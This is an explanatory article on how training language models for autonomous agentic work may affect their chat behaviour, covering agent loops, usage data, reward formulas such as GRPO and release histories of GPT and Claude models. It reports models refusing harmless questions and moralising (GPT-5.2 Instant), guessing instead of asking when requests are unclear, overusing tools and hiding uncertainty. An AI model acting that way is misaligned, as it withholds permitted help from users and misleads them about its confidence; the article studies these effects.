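# Trade-offs between training language models for autonomous work and for chat

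## How does autonomous work differ from chat, and how are models trained for each?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being roughly three-quarters of an English word. Most people know these models through chat, where a person types a message to a chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, reads the reply and answers it. Developers now also sell the models as agents for autonomous, or agentic, work, in which the model carries out a task such as repairing software over many steps, calling tools and reading the results with little or no human input.

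The same model is often used for both autonomous work and chat. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists it as available to individual subscribers and to developers who build their own products on it. A change that Anthropic makes to improve long unattended tasks can therefore affect someone who only wants advice about a letter. The suspected side effects include longer answers, denser prose, needless tool use and a tendency to continue when the user would have welcomed a question. To judge those suspicions, it helps to know what agents do and what their developers rewarded in training.

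### One bug fix and one question

If a small online shop's software adds tax twice to refunds, the owner's programmer might open a coding agent and type a one-line complaint. The model has not yet seen any of the shop's code. It can only produce text, but that text can include a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search these files for the word refund". The software around the model, called the harness, runs the search, adds the result to everything written so far and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then requests one of the files, finds two functions that both add tax, and has the harness edit one of them and run the shop's tests. Two tests fail. The harness adds the error messages to the text, the model changes another line, and the tests pass. The model then writes a final report of what was wrong, what changed and which tests ran. The harness treats this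 message as the end of the job because it contains no tool call.

*TraceLab*, a University of Washington study of coding agents by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, names the levels of this loop. A session is the whole sitting, with its accumulated history. Within it, the user makes one or more requests, and the agent resolves each request in steps. A step is a single run of the model plus any tool calls it produces. The user triggers the first step of each request, and tool results trigger the rest.

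In a chat exchange, someone might ask whether cooked rice can be frozen and how long it keeps. The model runs once, perhaps after a web search, and the person reads the whole answer within seconds after it appears.

In the bug fix, most of what the model writes goes to the harness, which needs the right format but not good prose. The programmer may glance at progress updates while the task is running, or may read only the final report. By then the model may have built twenty more steps on a misreading of the request at the second step, and may have changed or deleted real files. But if the agent stops to ask a question while the programmer is away, it sits idle until they return. The tests do catch some errors with nobody watching. With the rice question, a wrong answer does no harm until the person acts on it, and a misunderstanding takes one more message to clear up, but there are no tests,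 so only the reader can catch errors.

Besides tools, the harness supplies a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and contains standing instructions from the product's developer. These might call for short answers, forbid certain commands or describe the files at hand, so the same model can be curt in a terminal and chatty in a phone app. Many models also write reasoning text before or between the messages that the user sees. Outsiders can seldom study this text in full; in the logs of the two coding agents that Zhu and colleagues examined, it was encrypted. An effort setting controls how much a model thinks and works before it answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels for Claude Fable 5, from low to max, on top of an automatic adjustment to the difficulty of the prompt. Any of these can alter a model's behaviour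 while the model itself stays the same, which makes complaints about "the new model" hard to interpret.

### What people do with agents and with chatbots

Zhu and the other Washington researchers built their trace from their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. It covers 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026 and contains about 4,300 sessions, 350,000 steps and 430,000 tool calls. Its most striking feature is how much more the model read than it wrote in a single step. At the median, the model read about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, the length of a novel, plus 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. The researchers had expected longer outputs because these models reason at length. They attribute the short outputs to constant tool calls, which break up the writing.

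A request took 8.8 runs of the model, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes on average, but these averages overstate how independently the agent usually worked. The median request took two tool calls and 38 seconds, which is not far from a chat exchange, while the longest 1% took 113 tool calls or more. Waiting for the human made up 92% of session time. Sessions left open for days inflate that figure, which falls to 64% if each pause is capped at an hour. The data come from systems researchers, who are not typical users.

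Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this with a much larger sample, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Anthropic used a model to attribute each decision in the transcripts to the person or to Claude. By this measure, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. Experts' prompts led to more unattended work than novices' did, with about twelve actions and 3,200 words per prompt compared with five actions and 600 words. Anthropic excluded sessions that run with no person present, which make up a substantial share of activity, so these figures only describe agentic work in which a person takes part.

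They also show agents taking on work that used to be done in chat. Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while data analysis and writing documents roughly doubled, to about 20%.

Chat use is far bigger than autonomous use, and people use chat for quite different things. ChatGPT and its sister products had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT messages is the usual reference for what people want from chat. According to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up 29% of messages in June 2025, information-seeking and writing 24% each, and computer programming 4.2%. Sorted by intent, 49% of messages were requests for information or advice, and 40% were requests for the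 chatbot to produce something.

OpenAI has since published a longer series, *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs from July 2024 to September 2026 and covers only personal accounts. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) examines the underlying spreadsheets, which are based on a million messages a month from adults, classified by a language model.

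| Share of personal ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Help with programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Looking things up accounts for about another fifth, roughly level with writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). These numbers do not exactly match those of the 2025 study because OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated the earlier months (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The data also exclude business accounts and Codex, so the steep fall in technical help may partly reflect programmers taking their questions to coding agents that the data do not cover.

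*State of the Prompt*, an independent Rutgers University project, draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from the year to June 2026, shared by a panel of Americans. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. Four in five health conversations asked a question, and only 6% wanted ChatGPT to write or produce something. Users asked ChatGPT for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited a source from elsewhere in 0.36%. Some will have checked answers elsewhere without mentioning it, but this is far less checking than code gets from a test suite that runs after every edit.

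### What each stage of training rewards

Developers keep their exact recipes to themselves, and they mix and repeat the stages. The standard sequence has four.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model works through trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, and at every point assigns a probability to each token that might come next. It then receives a penalty, and no reward, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty. The penalty does not measure helpfulness. A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, and may well follow a question with five more questions, because the web contains lists of questions.

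Supervised fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that answers. People or other models write examples of good behaviour, and the model trains to match them token by token, with the same penalty as in pretraining, normally applied only to the assistant's side of the example. Training on questions with clear answers teaches the model to behave like a chatbot, while training on complete records of a repair job, with tool calls, error messages and a final report, teaches it to behave like an agent.

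In preference training, the model writes two or more replies to one prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. If reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The language model then practises writing replies that score highly, with a deduction for drifting too far from where it started. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, and some replace the human judge with a model that follows written principles.) This training rewards replies that a judge, or a model of one, likes on reading them, which covers clarity, tone and apparent correctness. It rewards actual correctness only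 as far as the judge can detect it, and a judge who reads a program without running it may not be able to tell whether it works.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the judge with an automatic check. For agentic work, the developer builds simulated environments. One might contain a copy of a real code repository with a known bug, a set of tools, and some tests that the model cannot see. The model makes an attempt, which may take dozens of steps, and then the tests run. In the simplest version, the model receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

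A common way to train on such a limited signal is to have the model try the same task several times and compare the attempts. If three of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.375. Each passing attempt is 0.625 above average and each failing one 0.375 below. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. In this basic form, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless search or a garbled progress update in a successful run is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug. Developers use the same method on mathematics problems with known answers. Attempts that work through the problem before answering succeed more often, and much of models' habit of writing long reasoning text comes from this training.

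This last reward doesn't depend on whether a person could follow what the model wrote, unless the developer adds a separate term for that. This is one reason to suspect that the training might affect the model's responses in chat.

### Why developers train for autonomous work

The shift in emphasis from chat to autonomous work was visible by late 2024. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, described it in *From Optimizing for People to Optimizing for Machines*, a letter that can be dated to that time because it treats Anthropic's first computer-using model as recent news. Ng wrote that after ChatGPT's success, developers tuned their models mainly to give consumers a good experience, and a large fraction of the fine-tuning data consisted of the sort of questions people type into a chatbot. Agents also have to check their own output, write plans, use tools and work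 with other agents.

Ng saw models gaining new abilities in a regular sequence. Application builders first use elaborate prompts to get the behaviour from a general model. A few with valuable products then fine-tune their own model. Once enough customers want the ability, the big providers train it into their models. Tool calls had already followed this sequence. Early on, builders described the available functions in the prompt and wrote separate software to extract the model's request from its reply. Tool calls became much more reliable when GPT-4 and its rivals supported them natively. Ng expected large gains for agents over the next few years and raised no concern about conversation.

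*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work an agent can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the job for a client. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

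In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Evaluators rated 46% of the agents' products as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief specified eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, two versions later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3% at high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

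Better models explain only part of that sixteenfold rise. The July round used a new harness in which a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The harness also affected scores in the original tests, where GPT-5 scored 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen and 1.7% when it used typed commands. Still, Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.2 at more than twice the 17.9% scored by its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1. If Anthropic tested both under similar conditions, a good part of the recent gain came from the model.

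A high score on the index also doesn't mean that a model can replace a colleague. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The index also doesn't measure how well models work through conversation, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded every project that required interaction with the client, such as tutoring. The climb from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore took place entirely on work done from a written brief, where the models could not ask the client questions.

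## Why might training for autonomous work change behaviour in chat?

A model can get better at finishing jobs alone and worse to talk to for any of several reasons. These reasons have different remedies, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another, even though people call them all trade-offs.

### Conflicting ideals, interference and allocation

Sometimes the best behaviour in one use is wrong in the other. Suppose a shop owner asks a model to clean up the customer list, which could mean removing duplicate entries or removing people who no longer buy anything. If the owner is at the screen, the model should ask which they mean. If the owner has gone home and wants the list by morning, the model should probably remove only the duplicates, keep a copy of the original and explain the choice in its final report. No training can make a single fixed habit right for both situations, but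 a model that can tell whether anyone is there to answer could behave well in both. To show that such a conflict exists, researchers would have to find that people in the two situations want opposite things from the same model.

Interference is a side effect in which training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another, although the second task didn't call for the change. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on maths problems and found that the models largely stopped admitting ignorance, even on factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. This change was unintended, and good maths doesn't require it. To show interference, researchers need to compare two copies of a model, one with the extra training and one without, on the same prompts and in the same harness. Comparing two commercial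 releases isn't enough, because the developer has usually changed many things between them.

Allocation is how a company divides its resources between agentic training and chat. A company might pay engineers to build simulated coding environments and stop paying people to compare drafts of condolence letters. Chat could then stagnate or decline even if the coding practice did it no harm. Records of staff, data and computing power would be direct evidence of this, but companies rarely publish them. An experiment could also separate allocation from interference by removing the agentic training without replacing it. If chat improves, the agentic training was interfering with it, and if chat stays the same, it was probably short of resources.

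Most of the speculation about newer models concerns interference, and researchers and users have proposed several routes by which it could happen.

### The reward depends on the result and not on the prose

Basic outcome-based training reinforces everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including any terse shorthand that other readers might not follow. Nothing in the reward corrects a gradual drift towards writing this way.

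The best-known example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, skipping supervised fine-tuning. It reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning at the start and trained for consistent language. It then fine-tuned the model on data that included non-reasoning examples and ran another round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

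R1-Zero shows that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce readable prose by itself, but not that such training ruins prose that was already good, because R1-Zero had never learned to write for a reader. A reward that ignores style also doesn't specifically favour bad style. If this route matters, style should drift towards whatever style the successful attempts happened to have, and it should drift furthest in text that no reader ever scored, such as reasoning text and notes between tool calls. It would count against this explanation if prose stayed the same through long outcome-based training, or if it got just as bad when the developer rewarded readability throughout.

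### A question earns nothing when nobody is there to answer

Most training tasks for agents have no user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) points out that the prompts in existing datasets are deliberately precise enough for a model to solve the task from the first message alone. If the model asks a question anyway, a typical harness ends the job because the message contains no tool call. The tests then run on the unrepaired code, and the attempt scores 0.

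The size of the resulting penalty follows from the training formula. The practice of comparing several attempts at one task is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. If the attempts in a group earn rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

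Every token in the attempt receives this advantage. The division rescales the whole group by one factor, so it can wait.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an ambiguous task. In two it asks what the user meant and scores 0. In the other eight it guesses, with a 60% chance of being right and scoring 1, and scores 0 if wrong. The expected mean reward is (2 × 0 + 8 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.48.

| What the model does | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
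|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0 | −0.48 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.48 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | +0.52 |
| Guesses, on average | 0.6 | +0.12 |

Training makes the model less likely to ask and more likely to guess. The full formula divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.5 here, so it roughly doubles each figure. A question receives exactly the same penalty as a wrong guess. As questions become rarer, the mean reward rises towards 0.6, and the penalty for each remaining question grows.

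Now put a user at the keyboard. Answering a question costs the user 1 minute, and discovering and undoing a wrong guess costs 20. Guessing costs 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so asking is far better. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a guess is right, *d* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, the model should ask when

(1 − *p*) · *d* > *c*

With these numbers, the model should guess only if it is more than 95% sure, assuming that the answer to its question would settle the matter. For an overnight job, *c* includes the hours of waiting. If a question would hold up the work for eight hours and a wrong guess still wastes 20 minutes, guessing is better however unsure the model is. The same level of uncertainty can therefore call for a question in chat and a guess in autonomous work, as with the customer list. The training reward in the example matches neither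 situation. It penalises a wrong guess exactly as much as a question, so *d* equals *c* and the condition for asking can never hold.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If scoring gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a software repair either passes its tests or fails. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions, giving 0 for an abstention and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.95 gives a deduction of 19, which matches the case of the user at the keyboard, where a right guess saves 1 minute compared with asking and a wrong one wastes 19. Without a stated threshold,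 they note, no single model is best in general unless it is always right.

### From self-contained benchmarks to bold guesses

Choosing between candidate models on their benchmark scores could leave a developer with a model that guesses boldly, even if the developer never trained for it. In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, the blogger Mun logadan (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The blogger and several colleagues found Opus 5 more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but more tiresome, because the older models stopped to ask when a request was unclear and didn't revise plans without permission. The blogger argues that a good benchmark task is self-contained, so a model can pass without guessing what the task's creator had in mind. Selecting models on such tasks, or training on them, favours those that make bold and usually correct assumptions. The same boldness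 does damage in real work, where the instructions always leave something out.

Mun logadan puts this part of the post under the heading "Baseless speculation", but its premises are sounder than that. Sun and colleagues say the same about dataset prompts, and Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, observe that current coding benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a solution reached by asking. The inference from these premises to Opus 5 is much weaker, because it rests on the impressions of a few colleagues. The same post also praises Fable, another Anthropic model that does well on benchmarks. Benchmark pressure alone can't explain why Fable asks and Opus 5 doesn't, unless the pressure was greater for Opus 5.

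The argument is also incomplete, because a model that learns not to ask questions on truly self-contained tasks has learned the correct behaviour. Problems arise if the model never trains on a task where a question would have helped, or if supposedly complete tasks require an arbitrary choice, as in the example with ten attempts.

Developers can also add a simulated user to the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes several systems in which a second language model plays the user and the agent practises travel planning, persuasion or working out what someone wants. Sun and colleagues built one by rewriting precise software and research tasks into vague ones, while the simulated user kept the precise version. The reward included a small bonus if every question was easy for the user to answer. It deducted 0.1 for each question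 the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do research. After training, the model asked at least one question on all of the vague software tasks, up from half, and still seldom asked on precise ones. In a comparison run without this part of the reward, the model asked more and more questions that burdened the user, as the rule predicts when *c* is zero.

Trinh and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler scheme. They removed or obscured key facts in coding and database tasks, then gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question that uncovered a missing fact and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The model also received a reward at the end for the share of missing facts it had uncovered. Both its questions and its success rate improved.

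These experiments show that a suitable reward can teach a model to ask questions, but not that ordinary agentic training makes it stop. The closest thing to a test of that is another run, in which Sun and colleagues rewarded only task success. The score for sparing the user effort barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.5 on software tasks and from 37.6 to 39.6 on research. Compliance with the user's stated preferences about the interaction fell much more, from 69.1 to 57.4 on software tasks and from 64.8 to 48.2 on research. But a simulated user was available in that run, so asking a question could still help the model succeed. If models stop asking because no user is present in training, questions on ambiguous tasks should become less common after training without a user, but not after training with one. If they declined equally in both cases, the missing user would not be the reason.

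### Tools are always present and often free

During agentic training, tools are available at every step, and there is usually no penalty for calling them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that this includes needless calls, so long as the final answer is right. The lack of a penalty alone wouldn't make calls more frequent. But if searching or running code helps on most training tasks, successful attempts will contain many calls, and training will reinforce the needless ones along with the useful ones.

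Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths problems in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. When they rewarded only correct answers, the number of rounds of tool calls rose steadily over training, ending 65% higher. When they rewarded efficiency as well, tool use fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than a comparison between finished products, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the effect on behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same failure in search agents. Without a reward for efficiency, they send many near-identical queries, and their accuracy doesn't rise.

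Training does not always increase tool use. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a method called ReTool increasingly answered without tools, even as its accuracy in training rose. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for correct answers about images kept making about one tool call per example. Yet in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter ReTool model made about three calls per easy maths question, twice as many as an ordinary model of the same size.

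So leaving tool calls unpenalised doesn't always lead to overuse. Training plausibly amplifies whatever behaviour coincided with success early on. About a fifth of the small ReTool model's calls failed to run, so it may have done better by solving problems without code, while a model that writes good code would learn to use it. Reward is also not the only cause of overuse. Zeng and colleagues found needless calls in open models without this training, and trace some of them to models misjudging what they can answer without tools.

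This explanation predicts that models will run needless searches and calculations in chat when tools are switched on, and that this will happen mostly with models whose training tasks rewarded tool use. The explanation would be much weaker if models penalized for each tool call in training overused tools just as much.

### Longer attempts succeed more often, and some formulas favour length

Persistence improves results on hard tasks. *IterResearch* (2025) tested a research agent on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1% when the limit was raised from 2 turns to 2,048, although the agent used only 80 turns on average. *MiroThinker* (2025) compared two versions of a 30-billion-parameter research agent. The version trained with reinforcement learning took many more steps than the one with only supervised fine-tuning,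 and scored 8 to 10 points higher.

However, *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) found that an agent's shorter runs generally succeeded more often, and that runs with more than 40 tool calls succeeded only 17.5% of the time. The findings are compatible, because easy tasks end quickly and hard ones take longer. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so its effect on length depends on whether longer attempts at a given task do better, which none of these studies isolates. This length is also mostly steps and reasoning text, so this route would lead to more checking and longer waits in chat, and only indirectly to longer replies.

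The original GRPO formula can make a model's responses longer without earning more reward. It averages the advantages of an attempt's tokens over that attempt's own length, so each token carries the advantage divided by the number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favours longer responses when the model is wrong. Suppose two wrong guesses from the earlier example, each with an advantage of −0.48, differ in length. Every token gets −0.0024 in a guess 200 tokens long, but only −0.00024, a tenth of the penalty, in one 2,000 tokens long. Among right answers, training favours the short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

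The correction is called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum length allowed, so that equal advantages count equally per token. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with each formula. Responses grew under both as the model improved. With the original formula, they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. The corrected formula limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without hurting performance. The bias therefore explains part of the growth, and some of the rest probably reflects useful work. Liu and colleagues also found the same kind of bias in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training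 method.

The effect of this bias depends on how often the model succeeds. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how training only on right answers favours shorter responses, while training only on wrong ones favours longer responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two pressures roughly balance in ordinary GRPO, so the overall effect is usually small. In GSPO, a variant that scores whole responses, the effect is stronger and makes responses shorter. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO wrote longer wrong answers than right ones. The bias would produce that pattern, but so would hard questions, which lead to both long reasoning and mistakes. Another common variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives equal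 advantages equal weight per token.

Outsiders don't know which formula any commercial model was trained with, and the fix is public and easy to apply. If the bias does reach chat, the extra length should appear mainly on hard questions and in wrong answers, so the bias gives no reason to expect long replies to simple questions, such as how to freeze rice.

### The same weights serve both uses

A model might pick up habits in a training environment, but they change its behaviour in chat only if they carry over to that setting. They can carry over because the same weights produce both autonomous work and chat replies. They may not, because a model can learn to act differently depending on its context, and a chat has a different system prompt, different tools and a different style of request.

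An experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song shows that habits learned in one kind of task can carry over to another. In their standard training, every maths problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a point, just as asking a question earns nothing when there is no user to answer it. Although the training contained only maths, three of the four models then admitted ignorance on fewer than one in ten unanswerable factual questions. A small change to the training data can greatly reduce this problem, because the habit of admitting ignorance can carry over too. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the maths problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for saying "I don't know", one model admitted ignorance on 99% of the factual questions, compared with 9% after standard training, and another on 70%, compared with 1%. The smallest model improved much less. Accuracy on ordinary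 maths mostly fell by five points or less, but by up to ten on one set of 40 competition problems.

Good habits also carried over in the study by Trinh and colleagues. A model trained to ask questions only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and a model trained only on software tasks improved on database tasks. In the work on image questions, a habit persisted after the reward for it ended. The researchers first rewarded the model for using tools, then only for correct answers, but it kept making three to five tool calls per example.

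Other results show how much the setting matters. The model that Sun and colleagues trained asked questions about vague requests but not precise ones, so it had learned when to ask, not just to ask more. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that one OpenAI coding model asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in another harness, OpenCode. The paper conjectures that OpenAI's harness includes an explicit tool for asking questions. The model's weights were the same in both, so a product can hide or bring out a habit without retraining.

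All of these transfers are between fairly similar tasks, such as from maths to trivia or from databases to software, and none is from weeks of simulated coding to a conversation about a difficult relative. If shared weights cause the changes in chat, the changes should be clearest in chats that resemble agentic work, such as technical requests with tools switched on, and weaker in chats that resemble it less. A habit that appeared in a coding harness but not in a plain conversation with the same model would count against this explanation. To settle the question, researchers have to add agentic training to a model and then test it in ordinary conversation.

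## Has chat quality fallen between releases as agentic skill has risen?

Outsiders can't add agentic training to ChatGPT or Claude and measure the effect on conversation, so they have to compare successive releases and rely on what users report. Occasionally a developer also explains what went wrong. The clearest such explanation concerns GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

### What OpenAI admitted about GPT-5.2

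OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents a model for "professional work and long-running agents", and starts with spreadsheets, presentations, code and multi-step projects. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. None of the eight benchmark groups in the appendix rates prose or conversational style separately. OpenAI wrote only that people using ChatGPT day to day should find the model more structured, more reliable and "still enjoyable to talk to".

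At a town hall for developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model that OpenAI had promoted for natural conversation and help with writing. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided, "for good reason", to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, but that its bandwidth was limited and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

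This is good evidence for allocation as an explanation, because Altman knew where the staff and computing power had gone. But he gave no figures, and neglect is a comfortable explanation for a chief executive because a company can fix it by paying attention, whereas damage from the coding training itself would recur with every release. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* cited the remark in asking whether leading models can keep excelling at everything. Altman evidently thinks they can, and told the developers that even models meant for coding should write well.

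Altman's answer doesn't rule out the possibility that agentic training made GPT-5.2's writing worse. OpenAI would have seen much the same combination of better code and worse writing whether practice on code had made the prose tangled or the company had focused on other work. Separating the two causes would require a copy of GPT-5.2 without the agentic training, and Altman didn't mention one. GPT-4.5 is also an awkward comparison because it was probably a much larger model. OpenAI originally charged developers $150 per million tokens of its output, against $14 for GPT-5.2. Some of what people missed may have come from GPT-4.5's size.

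The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects users' reactions to each big release, had found the same split a month earlier. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (2025), programmers praised the model, including one who had it upgrade a large codebase for twelve hours with only a couple of prompts to continue. Users liked it much less for conversation. One wrote "Good at doing its job, horrific personality", another found it nitpicky and too eager to sound clever, and a student thought it had become worse at writing practice exams. A few people liked the lack of small talk.

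Mowshowitz advised readers to use Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of the same season, for most questions that didn't involve code. For coding, the advice was to try both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and keep whichever worked better. Mowshowitz thus preferred talking to a rival model with comparable coding skill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every developer faces a trade-off. This doesn't rule out that agentic training made chat worse at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 also came third on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, so a good score on such a test doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy talking to the model.

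### Did later GPT models write better?

Altman told the developers that future GPT-5 models would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI first tried to fix the problem in March 2026 with *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), an update to the fast model that ChatGPT users rely on most. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused harmless questions, moralised before answering, and had a tone that could feel "cringe". In one example, a user asks for trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by explaining at length what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow and the distance and supplies a formula.

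OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant made up 26.8% fewer facts with web search and 19.7% fewer without it on questions about medicine, law and finance. As evidence of better writing, it printed two short poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last round and explained why the newer one was better. The newer poem has more observed detail, such as a chipped blue rail and a waiting dog. But one pair of poems chosen by the company selling the model can't show how large the improvement was. The older poem also came from GPT-5.2, so OpenAI never made the comparison that Altman had promised to win.

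The needless refusals and unrequested reassurance ("Stop. Take a breath.") that OpenAI listed as faults more plausibly come from safety training and preference training, where developers deliberately reward caution and warmth, than from training on coding. If so, the best-documented decline in chat had at least two causes, and only one of them, the neglect of writing, had much to do with agentic work.

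Other signs of recovery are scattered. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, Mowshowitz found GPT-5.4 worth consulting alongside Claude on questions that need more than a quick answer, which hadn't been true of GPT-5.2. EVY, a company that sells a writing assistant for Macs, lists scores from EQ-Bench's creative-writing test for April 2026. GPT-5.5 was second with 2024 points, between Claude Opus 4.7 with 2216 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1991. That is a respectable place for OpenAI, although the test is judged by a language model. The writing of OpenAI's models has probably improved since GPT-5.2, but it is unclear whether it has overtaken GPT-4.5's, because none of these comparisons includes that model.

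By November 2026 OpenAI was making a similar apology again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the line "A new standard for professional work". The same day, Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritise this in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Altman's message in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found the feedback mostly negative, and describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

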